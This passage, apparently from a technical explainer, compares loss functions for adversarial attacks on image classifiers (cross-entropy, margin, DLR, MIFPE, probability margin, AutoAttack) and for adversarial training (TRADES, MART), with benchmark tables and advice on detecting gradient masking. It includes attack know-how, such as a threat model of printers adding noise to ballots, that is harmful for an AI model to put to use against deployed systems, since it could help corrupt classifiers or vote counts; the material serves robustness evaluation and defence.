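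One of the four, trained with adversarial interpolation, had an especially misleading loss. Around one image, the margin loss was flat in the direction that lowered the true class's logit and rose steeply in the opposite direction. The attack could succeed there by raising the true class's logit, because the competing class's logit rose faster.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, the margin decomposition attack, runs PGD in two stages. For the first $K'$ steps it maximises a single term, $z_{max}$ on even-numbered restarts and $-z_y$ on odd-numbered ones, to move the image to a region where the two slopes are better balanced. From step $K'$ onwards it maximises the full margin loss to seek a misclassification. On six of the 17 defences they examined, the attack lowered measured accuracy to more than two percentage points below the result of the best single attack they compared it with. They name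 label smoothing, which changes the training labels, as a major cause.

The DLR loss offers some protection against this kind of imbalance. On a correctly classified image, it gives less weight to lowering the true class's logit than to raising the runner-up's, and the ratio of the two weights is one minus the absolute value of the loss. For logits of (3, 1, 0), the ratio is one third. If the wrong classes' logits are nearly equal, the ratio is close to zero, and the true class's slope can hardly dominate. Croce and Hein's results on the adversarial interpolation network are consistent with this. The best fixed-step PGD attack left an accuracy of 62.52% with cross-entropy, 57.87% with the margin loss and 46.72% with the DLR loss.

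### The floating-point account

Yu and Xu's own remedy keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits at every step. They call it MIFPE, for minimising the impact of floating-point errors:

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}} = \text{CE}\left(\frac{T\,z}{\Delta},\ y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}$$

The rescaling makes the gap between the two largest logits equal to $T$, which is set to about 1. The cat picture's logits become (1.5, 0.5, 0), whether they started as (3, 1, 0) or (300, 100, 0). The gradient computation treats $\Delta$ as a constant. Otherwise, a two-class model's scaled gap would always be exactly $T$ on correctly classified images, so the loss would be constant and its gradient zero.

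Yu and Xu compared the losses in 100-step PGD attacks with the same momentum and step-size schedule. The table gives the robust accuracy for five of their networks. The last column gives the lowest robust accuracy on RobustBench at the time, from attack ensembles that used at least 4,900 steps.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
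| CIFAR-10, hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MNIST, fast adversarial training | 86.82% | 86.96% | 87.42% | 86.57% | 82.93% |

MIFPE gave the lowest accuracy of the four losses on every network tested. The improvement doesn't depend on the schedule or the momentum, since it was just as large with plain PGD on TRADES, where accuracy was 55.46% with cross-entropy and 53.42% with MIFPE. On the MNIST network, accuracy under MIFPE was still more than three points above the lowest known value.

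Underflow explains the first row but not the other CIFAR-10 rows. The logit gaps stayed below 10 on TRADES and below about 1 on the hypersphere network, far below the threshold of 103. Yu and Xu attribute the remaining gains to rounding. In a half-precision calculation with two classes, they found that the relative error of the gradient was smallest near $T = 1$ and grew as $T$ rose or fell from there. When they attacked the TRADES network with $T$ fixed at various values, the attack was strongest at about the same value.

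Another of Yu and Xu's experiments counts against this explanation. They repeated the attacks on TRADES in half, single and double precision, and the accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed. Double precision rounds about 500 million times more finely than single precision, so if rounding caused the two-point difference between cross-entropy and MIFPE, double precision should have removed most of it. They conclude that higher precision is not a solution, but the result also suggests that rounding was not the main problem.

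A more likely reason is that rescaling changes the weights of the wrong classes, even in exact arithmetic. Suppose an attack has brought a cat picture close to the decision boundary, with logits of 1.1 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0 for ship. Ordinary cross-entropy still gives ship 27% of the weight on the wrong classes, although only dog is close to overtaking cat. MIFPE rescales the logits to (11, 10, 0), which reduces ship's share to less than 0.01%. Far from the boundary, where the wrong classes' logits are close together compared with their distance from the true class's, MIFPE spreads the weight more evenly. The attack therefore pushes toward many classes at first and concentrates on one as it nears the boundary. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's most effective order, cross-entropy followed by the DLR loss, has a similar effect.

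This would also explain what Yu and Xu saw when they tracked images on which cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. Under cross-entropy, the margin fell almost to zero within a few steps and then stayed positive. They attribute this to rounding errors near the boundary, but an attack that keeps pushing towards several classes at once can stall in the same way.

They also report that attacks grow stronger as more logits contribute to the gradient, and they present this as a weakness of the margin and DLR losses. But they excluded the smaller logits by increasing the scale until the corresponding probabilities underflowed. This changed both the number of logits and the scale, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

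Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed $T$ with a value computed afresh at each step. For an image that the model still classifies correctly, they bound the relative error of the gradient's main term by

$$\delta(t) \le \frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{c\,(1-p^{c}_{\pi_1})\,\lvert\nabla_x(z_{\pi_2}-z_{\pi_1})\rvert}, \qquad c = \frac{t}{\Delta}$$

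Here $p^{c}_{\pi_1}$ is the top class's probability after scaling, and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the rounding limit of the number format, $2^{-23}$ in single precision. The scale does not affect the gradient in the denominator, so the bound is lowest where $c(1-p^{c}_{\pi_1})$ is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\,B(B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B=\sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})}, \qquad S=\sum_j (z_j - z_{\pi_1})\,e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})}$$

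Both $B$ and $S$ depend on $t$, so the attacker has to solve this equation numerically. With two classes, $t^*$ is always about 1.28. For the cat picture it is about 1.23 at any scale. Misclassified images and targeted attacks have their own formulas.

The bound assumes a fixed absolute limit on rounding error. In floating-point arithmetic, that limit is roughly proportional to the number's size, except for extremely small numbers, so the bound probably overstates the error when $t$ is small.

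The new formula brought little practical gain. Across 30 networks, it lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.19 percentage points compared with MIFPE, and it did slightly worse on both ImageNet networks. Yu and colleagues report consistent improvements over GAMA-PGD, a rival 100-step attack, but in their results GAMA-PGD was stronger on both ImageNet networks and on two of the three CIFAR-100 networks. If the best scale is near 1, its exact value seems to make little difference.

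### How to recognise a masked gradient

Rescaling the logits is an easy test. It can't change the true robust accuracy, so if the measured accuracy changes, at least one of the measurements was too high. Counting the exact zeros in the gradient, as Croce and Hein did, can then show whether underflow is the cause.

Imbalanced gradients can pass both checks because they are not zero. Ma and colleagues also found that the usual methods for detecting gradient masking miss them. They suggest running separate attacks with $z_{max}$ and $-z_y$ as the loss. If either attack makes the model misclassify more images than an attack with the full margin loss does, the margin loss's gradient is misleading.

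Comparing step sizes can also help detect an unusable gradient. A step of twice the budget moves a pixel value from one edge of its allowed range to the other, so PGD with such steps resembles a random search partly guided by the gradient. On most networks it does worse than PGD with small steps. On the adversarial interpolation network, however, it lowered accuracy under cross-entropy to 62.52%, compared with 71.69% for steps of a tenth of the budget. Small steps should be better at following a useful gradient, so this reversal suggests that the gradient isn't useful.

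Testers can also use an attack that needs no gradient, such as Square Attack. If it succeeds on images where the gradient attacks failed, those attacks overestimated the robustness, as happened with the k-winners-take-all network. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.56%, about two points lower than APGD did. Such a small difference suggests a hard search more than a missing gradient.

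A failed gradient-free attack is much weaker evidence. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that such attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles, which combine several models and vary their output from run to run. When Croce and Hein tested one randomised ensemble, its accuracy was 78.61% under Square Attack but 48.81% under APGD on cross-entropy, with 20 gradients averaged at each step to reduce noise. Cross-entropy has an advantage against such defences because it keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first misclassification, so the prediction is more likely to remain wrong on the next run.

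Carlini and colleagues recommend raising the perturbation budget until the attack ought to succeed. If every pixel value can change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier assigns the same class to all these grey images, so its true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, is at most 10%. If an attack leaves accuracy above 10% at this budget, it has failed, and its results at 8/255 are not trustworthy either.

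## How much measured robustness changes with the attack loss

The network by Atzmon and colleagues had logits in the thousands, and switching the attack loss from cross-entropy to the margin loss halved its measured robust accuracy. Few networks have logits that large. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, the choice of loss usually changes measured robust accuracy by a point or two, and sometimes cross-entropy is the stronger attack.

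Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks with APGD, using 100 steps and five restarts each time and changing only the loss. The mean robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss. Changing the optimiser had a smaller effect. When they replaced APGD with ordinary PGD, using momentum and a fixed step of a quarter of the perturbation budget, the three means rose by 0.84, 0.96 and 1.94 points.

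The means don't describe a typical network well, though. The entire difference between the cross-entropy and DLR means comes from ten of the 43 networks, on which the DLR loss gave an accuracy more than four points lower than cross-entropy did. One of the ten, by Pang and colleagues, contributes more than a third of the difference. On the other 33 networks, cross-entropy was stronger by about a third of a point on average. Cross-entropy gave the lower accuracy on at least 19 of the 43 networks, and on the median network the two losses gave accuracies within half a point of each other.

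The case for DLR over the margin loss also rests on a few networks where the margin loss does much worse. Comparing the best run of each loss, Croce and Hein found that the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

They repeated the comparison on six networks trained to resist changes of limited Euclidean length, and the results differed only marginally between losses. This may have more to do with the networks than with the distance measure. The published robustness figures for these six were at most 6.79 points too high, whereas eight of the networks in the other group had figures that were more than 30 points too high.

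### What AutoAttack combines

Since no loss was reliable on every network, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that fail for different reasons.

- **APGD on cross-entropy** makes one untargeted run of 100 steps.
- **APGD on the targeted DLR loss** makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- **FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, again with nine target classes. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
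- **Square Attack** makes one random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

APGD adjusts its step size automatically, so the tester does not set one. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of its 100 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. This moves the search from exploring the perturbation set with large steps to searching around the best point with small ones.

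Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks. The targeted DLR attack alone gave lower robust accuracy than published for 45 of the 49 networks, and the cross-entropy attack alone did so for 21.

Some of their results for individual attacks show very large gaps between losses, but those attacks also differ in the number of searches, with one for cross-entropy and nine for DLR. The last two columns of this table come from their controlled comparison, which ran five untargeted searches with each loss.

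| CIFAR-10 network | Cross-entropy, 1 search | Targeted DLR, 9 searches | Cross-entropy, 5 searches | Untargeted DLR, 5 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.56% | 46.03% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 78.94% | 44.50% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 85.58% | 0.49% |

For the network by Mądry and colleagues, DLR looks slightly stronger when it gets nine targeted searches and cross-entropy gets one, but cross-entropy is stronger by 1.47 points when both get the same number. On the other two networks, the extra searches explain very little of the difference between the losses. The network by Pang and colleagues had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. A tester who relied on cross-entropy would have measured almost 90%, although the network has no robustness at this budget.

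Whether an attack targets specific classes can matter as much as the loss formula. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Kim and Wang, untargeted DLR with five restarts reduced accuracy to 48.41%, while targeted DLR with nine target classes reduced it to 35.93%. The targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, but on MNIST it was weaker more often than stronger.

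Combining the attacks lowers measured accuracy further because they succeed on different images. One defence by Wang and Zhang had an accuracy of 59.09% under cross-entropy, 33.61% under targeted DLR, 31.19% under FAB and 64.22% under Square Attack. It classified only 29.35% of the images correctly under all four, so FAB, the best single attack, had failed on 184 of the 10,000 test images that another attack could break.

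### Randomised defences

Untargeted attacks lowered accuracy more with cross-entropy than with DLR in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests of randomised classifiers. For example, one classifier by Yang and colleagues kept 21.5% accuracy under cross-entropy and 24.3% under DLR.

After the first misclassification, an attack using cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability, but one using the DLR loss can stall. Suppose an attacked cat picture has logits of 3 for dog, 1 for ship and 0 for cat. Because the true class is in third place, the ratio's numerator and denominator are both 3, and the loss is 1. If the logits become 6, 2 and 0, the DLR loss is still 1, while cross-entropy rises from 3.17 to 6.02. The DLR loss has zero gradient as long as the true class stays in third place.

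This explanation is incomplete, because something besides randomness must favour cross-entropy on the family of classifiers by Grathwohl and colleagues. Randomness has little influence in this family, yet it accounts for the six largest gaps, with cross-entropy ahead by 3.5 to 5.4 points. Croce and Hein attacked the least random member of the family as if it were deterministic and reused the resulting images on the others. On the three classifiers outside the family, where randomness does matter, cross-entropy's advantage was 0.6, 1.8 and 2.8 points.

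FAB is a bad choice for any strongly randomised classifier because it stops at or just beyond the decision boundary, where a small variation in the model can undo the misclassification.

### Changing the loss during a run

A tester can also combine losses inside a single attack. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* divides a run of $T$ steps into $K$ equal stages and gives each stage its own loss:

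$$L(x,y)=\begin{cases} L_1(x,y) & t < T/K \\ L_2(x,y) & T/K \le t < 2T/K \\ \;\;\vdots \\ L_K(x,y) & (K-1)T/K \le t < T \end{cases}$$

Each stage starts from the point where the previous one ended, so the switch costs no extra gradients. The experiments used 100 steps, a fixed step size of a quarter of the budget and no random start, on 25 networks. These four show the pattern:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Cross-entropy, then margin | Cross-entropy, then DLR | Margin, then DLR |
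|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues | 52.24% | 52.59% | 53.55% | 50.29% | 50.22% | 52.63% |
| CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues | 56.00% | 51.88% | 51.97% | 51.45% | 51.43% | 51.86% |
| CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues | 33.17% | 30.84% | 32.34% | 29.43% | 29.43% | 30.83% |
| ImageNet, Salman and colleagues | 38.78% | 37.62% | 38.04% | 35.30% | 35.26% | 37.64% |

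On all 25 networks, attacks that started with cross-entropy and switched to the margin or DLR loss beat attacks that used any one loss throughout. Switching from the margin loss to DLR gained almost nothing, so variety alone doesn't explain the benefit. The margin and DLR losses both concentrate on the highest-scoring wrong class and so push the image in similar directions, whereas cross-entropy starts the run by pushing it towards many wrong classes at once.

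Cross-entropy came first in every pair that included it, so these experiments don't show whether the order matters. Using all three losses in turn changed the result very little, perhaps because each loss then had only 33 steps.

### A margin between probabilities

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, get a similar shift of emphasis from one formula. Their probability margin loss is

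$$L_{\text{PM}} = p_{max} - p_y$$

where $p_{max}$ is the largest probability of any wrong class. Like the margin loss, it is positive exactly when a wrong class leads. Its gradient combines those of two cross-entropy objectives:

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{PM}} = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\ln p_y) + p_{max}\,\nabla_x(\ln p_{max})$$

The first term lowers the probability of the true class, and the second raises the probability of the most likely wrong class. Any other wrong class $i$ receives a weight of $p_i(p_y - p_{max})$, which shrinks to zero as $p_{max}$ approaches $p_y$.

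For the cat picture with logits (3, 1, 0), the probability margin puts 87% of its wrong-class weight on dog and 13% on ship. Near the boundary, at (1.1, 1.0, 0), ship's share falls to 1.5%. Cross-entropy gives ship 27% in both cases. The probability margin therefore concentrates the weight on the class that is about to overtake cat, as MIFPE does by rescaling the logits.

A targeted version of the same function did badly in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 comparison, but their attack was sensitive to very small gradients, whereas PGD with sign steps uses only the gradient's sign. The loss can still do badly with PGD if the probabilities round to exactly 0 and 1, because the whole gradient is then zero. Xie and colleagues tested their loss on 29 leading networks from RobustBench, which are a poor sample for finding that problem.

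When used in PGD, the probability margin was a stronger loss than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 29. Its lead over the best of the three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points and averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet. The full method, the probability margin attack (PMA), applies the margin decomposition attack's two-stage procedure to $p_{max}$ and $-p_y$, with 25 of its 100 steps in the first stage. The "alternating" column below gives results for PGD that switches losses during the run.

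| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Probability margin | Alternating | PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues | 73.98% | 71.94% | 72.03% | 71.76% | 71.15% | 71.10% | 71.10% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | 48.19% | 43.90% | 43.93% | 43.66% | 43.00% | 42.83% | 42.68% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.47% | 59.31% | 59.80% | 57.97% | 57.50% | 57.35% | 57.26% |
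| ImageNet, mixed classifier | 67.55% | 59.79% | 61.05% | 59.20% | 59.29% | 58.65% | 58.31% |

The probability margin is the best single loss here, but PGD with alternating losses beat it on 28 of the 29 networks. PMA's advantage over the strongest earlier attack that uses similar compute was much smaller, at most 0.22 points, so much of its strength must come from the two stages and the shrinking steps. PMA still came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every network in about 3% of the time.

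### A million images

Because the attack needed little computation, Xie and colleagues could run it on a million images, taken from a collection of captioned web pictures after removing broken and unusual ones. The pictures had no ImageNet labels, so the researchers treated each network's prediction on the unaltered picture as the correct answer and counted an attack as successful if the prediction changed. They call the result relative robustness.

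For the five top-ranked ImageNet networks, relative robustness was above 59% on the ImageNet test images and below 19% on the web pictures. On the web pictures, PMA gave figures 3.56 to 11.86 points lower than PGD with cross-entropy did, so the choice of attack loss made a larger difference there than on most standard tests.

The number of images can't explain the drop, although Xie and colleagues describe it as a gap between small-scale and million-scale evaluation. They ran AutoAttack on a random sample of 10,000 of the web pictures, because the full set would have taken months, and measured robustness was again between 16% and 18%. A more likely explanation is that many web pictures show nothing from ImageNet's list of classes. The network still has to label them, and low-confidence predictions are easy to change. The figure therefore measures how stable predictions are on unfamiliar pictures,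 and it isn't comparable with robust accuracy on labelled ones.

### No best loss across tasks

All these comparisons use image classifiers. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, included data on phishing pages, network intrusions and malware. They broke well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them: four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient, three distances and four optimisers, each with or without a random start and with or without a change of variables. This produced 576 attacks, 568 of them new.

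For each data set and type of budget, they recorded the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks reached at each budget size. They then scored every attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve of these lowest accuracies. An attack that was best everywhere would have an area of zero, and none did.

They then tested 1,690 statements of the form "this component is better than that one under this condition". For ordinary networks, 472 of the comparisons between losses were statistically significant. Cross-entropy was better in 161 of these, the margin loss in 87, an objective that uses only the true class's logit in 224, and DLR in none. The comparisons reuse the same runs under overlapping conditions, so they aren't independent. In some attacks, the true-class objective also benefited from gradient weightings that take the other logits into account.

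Sheatsley and colleagues found that cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of paired comparisons on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, compared with about half on ordinary ones. Croce and Hein's averages favoured DLR, but they covered different networks. Sheatsley and colleagues trained all their robust networks on PGD images, as Mądry and colleagues did. Cross-entropy also won on the network by Mądry and colleagues when Croce and Hein gave both losses the same number of searches. DLR's large wins were on defences with unusual designs or training methods. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that an attack benefits from using the same loss as the training did.

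Attack rankings transferred poorly from one kind of network to another. On MNIST with a Euclidean perturbation budget, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on a robust one.

### Evaluating the attacks and the leaderboard

Two programs with the same name may not run the same attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from AttackBench, a benchmark that has compared 102 attacks on nine networks. AttackBench limits every attack to the same number of forward and backward passes and scores how closely the attack's accuracy curve follows the best combined result of all the attacks. A score of 100% means the attack matched that combined result at every perturbation budget.

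On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues say that such differences often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They don't separate these causes for APGD, so the 65-point gap can't be attributed to the loss alone. Still, a gap this large means that readers can't interpret a result if they are told only that the attack was APGD.

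*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of score to choose combinations of attacks automatically. Its attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. A greedy algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds queries wherever they improve the score most relative to the computation they require. The pool included separate versions of APGD for cross-entropy and DLR.

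The algorithm kept both the cross-entropy and DLR losses. With a separate limit on the change to each pixel value and 12,000 queries per image, it gave 3,200 queries to the cross-entropy version, 4,300 to the DLR version and the rest to two other attacks. It also kept both losses when the limit was on the Euclidean size of the change or on the total absolute change. This is better evidence for combining losses than a designer's preference, because the procedure did not reward variety for its own sake.

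Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. The 12,000-query version matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 10 of the 13 with per-pixel limits and on 12 with Euclidean limits. Most of the differences under per-pixel limits were a fraction of a point. They used 1,000 images per network. Because AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time, they reconstructed its curve from about ten budgets.

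According to Scionis and colleagues, RobustBench still ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a single budget for each distance. For most leading networks, this accuracy is close to the lowest that anyone can currently find. Xie and colleagues ran 17 attacks on ten leading CIFAR-10 networks and counted an image as robust only if all 17 failed. For nine of the networks, the resulting accuracy was at most 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's. The tenth, a mixture of classifiers, fell from 68.06% to 67.07%, and from third place to fifth among the ten.

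The choice of budget can change the ranking much more. When Scionis and colleagues varied the Euclidean budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places.

### Ballots and other two-class tasks

Standard tests can also be unsuited to the task. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a paper ballot is blank or filled. Their attacker compromises a ballot printer and adds faint noise to blank bubbles so the classifier counts votes nobody cast. They attacked four models, from a linear one with 2,001 parameters to an image transformer with 57 million.

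The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so a tester can't run AutoAttack's DLR component on a two-class ballot classifier without replacing the loss. With two classes, the same perturbation maximizes cross-entropy, the margin loss and the probability margin, so any difference in measured robustness must come from the search for that perturbation, for instance because a gradient vanishes. If the classifier is linear, the tester can calculate the worst case exactly and check whether the attack reached it.

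Kamal and colleagues also printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples. On the digital images, the most effective attacks limited the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean length of the change. After printing and scanning, the most effective attacks limited the total absolute change or the Euclidean length, depending on the model. The attack that lowers accuracy most on digital images may therefore not be the one that lowers it most on printed images.

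### What to report with a robust accuracy figure

A robustness report should include the formula for the loss that the attack maximised, with any rescaling of the logits, because names such as "CW" and "margin" are ambiguous. It should also specify whether the loss used logits or probabilities, whether the attack was targeted, how many wrong classes it tried, and how many steps and restarts each loss received. Without those numbers, readers can mistake the effect of running nine DLR searches for evidence that DLR is better than cross-entropy.

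If the tester used several losses, it helps to report the result for each one alongside the combined figure. A gap of tens of points between losses suggests gradient masking, and the combined figure hides that gap. The software library and its version matter too, as the two APGD scores from AttackBench show. For a randomised model, the report should also state how many gradients the attack averaged and how many times the tester repeated each prediction.

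The network by Mądry and colleagues correctly classifies 87.14% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without an attack. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel value, accuracy fell to 44.75% under one 100-step run of APGD on cross-entropy, 44.28% under nine APGD runs on the targeted DLR loss, 44.75% under nine targeted runs of FAB, and 53.10% under Square Attack with 5,000 queries. All four attacks failed on 44.04% of the images.

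## Loss functions for adversarial training

Changing the training loss produces a different network, while changing the attack loss only changes how robustness is measured. Testers then have to choose a loss for attacking the new network. If measured robust accuracy goes up, the new network may be more robust, or the attack may work less well on it.

### Splitting the robust error in two

Ordinary adversarial training minimises cross-entropy on altered images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the robust error instead and split it into two parts. Some images count as robust errors because the model misclassifies them even without an attack, which is the natural error. Others count because the model classifies the original correctly but misclassifies another point in the perturbation set, which is the boundary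 error. No image belongs to both groups, so

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Zhang and colleagues use a toy example to show that reducing natural error can conflict with reducing boundary error. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between two classes in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input is within $\epsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%. However, the attacker in this example can change the true label, which the usual budgets for photographs are meant to rule out, so the example doesn't prove that the conflict occurs with photographs.

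The split suggests a loss with one term for each part. With two classes, let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the model predict the sign of a score $f(x)$. For the natural error, a surrogate $\phi$ such as the hinge loss can replace the 0-1 error as usual, giving $\phi(f(x)\,y)$. A boundary error requires a point $x'$ in the perturbation set where the score has a different sign from $f(x)$, or is zero. If $\phi$ is an upper bound on the 0-1 error, then

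$$\text{boundary error} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

for any positive $\lambda$. The label has dropped out, because the model's prediction on the original image is already correct whenever a boundary error occurs.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the two terms together limit how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. They also construct cases that come arbitrarily close to this limit. Their check on networks trained to tell MNIST 1s from 3s is less informative. The two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007, but the networks' robust accuracy was above 99%, so there was little room for a large difference.

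For more than two classes, they replaced both terms with multi-class counterparts, a step they describe as heuristic. The result is the TRADES loss:

$$\text{CE}(p(x),y) + \beta\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)} \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the model's class probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta = 1/\lambda$ is a weight the developer chooses. Suppose an attack changes the cat picture's logits from (3, 1, 0) to (1.8, 1.9, 0). Ordinary adversarial training uses the cross-entropy at the altered picture, 0.820. TRADES uses the cross-entropy at the original, 0.170, plus $\beta$ times the divergence, 0.360. The total is 0.530 with $\beta = 1$ and 2.330 with $\beta = 6$.

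The training attack maximises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The divergence is at its minimum of zero at the original image, so its gradient there is also zero, and TRADES adds a little random noise before the first PGD step to address this. The divergence doesn't depend on the label, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled images.

### What the weight does

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with different loss weights and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

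| Weight β | Accuracy without attack | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 2 increased robust accuracy by 3.5 points and reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.8. Raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 1.0 point and reduced ordinary accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and reduced ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the trade-off depends heavily on the task.

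On a larger network with a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for ordinary adversarial training. Stronger attacks later lowered the TRADES figure to 53.08%. This is still well above the 44.04% accuracy of the network by Mądry and colleagues under AutoAttack, although the choice of loss may not explain the whole difference.

### More weight on misclassified images

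TRADES gives the divergence the same weight on every image. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested whether all images matter equally for robustness. They adversarially trained a small CIFAR-10 network and selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified without an attack, plus an equal number that it classified correctly. Then they trained the network again with one of the two sets left unperturbed. Robustness fell sharply when this was the misclassified set, but only slightly when it was the correctly classified set.

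For the misclassified images, the strength of the training attack hardly mattered, and FGSM worked about as well as PGD. Adding a divergence term to the loss on these images helped a lot, and more than adding it on the correctly classified ones. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the defender's loss and kept the usual cross-entropy attack. Their method, MART, minimises

$$-\ln p_y(x') - \ln\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\big) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

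The first term is the cross-entropy at the altered image $x'$, and the second penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class. The last factor, $1-p_y(x)$, is large when the model gives the true class a low probability on the original image. It replaces a hard division into correctly and incorrectly classified images, which gradient descent could not optimise. For the cat picture, the factor is 0.156. If the true class had been dog, the factor would have been 0.886 and given the same divergence almost six times the weight.

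Wang and colleagues compared the losses on a WideResNet-34-10, a 34-layer network with layers ten times the standard width. The table gives results for the most robust checkpoint (a saved version of the network) and the last one. The margin attack is PGD on the margin loss.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | 20-step PGD, best | 20-step PGD, last | Margin attack, best | Margin attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
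| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% | 48.47% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% | 51.12% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% | 54.53% |

At the best checkpoints, MART led ordinary adversarial training by 5.9 points under cross-entropy PGD but by 3.9 under the margin attack. TRADES's lead shrank from 3.7 points to 1.3. Part of the apparent benefit of both losses therefore came from testing with cross-entropy.

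Robey and colleagues found the same pattern with a ResNet-18. Under ten-step PGD, the best checkpoints reached 46.74% accuracy with ordinary adversarial training, 47.85% with TRADES and 49.08% with MART. Under APGD, the figures were 44.36%, 43.34% and 45.00%. MART's lead over ordinary adversarial training fell from 2.3 points to 0.6, and TRADES went from 1.1 points ahead to 1.0 behind.

Wang and colleagues checked for gradient masking. PGD was stronger than FGSM on their networks, attacks with access to the gradient were stronger than attacks without it, and a gradient-free attack did no better than PGD. But these checks can miss imbalanced gradients.

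### Moving the decision boundary away

A developer can also try to increase the distance from each image to the decision boundary. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, call this distance the margin, but it is a distance between images and not a gap between logits. For the three-input linear classifier described earlier, it is 0.325, the smallest budget at which FGSM reaches the boundary. With $d(x)$ for the distance, their objective is

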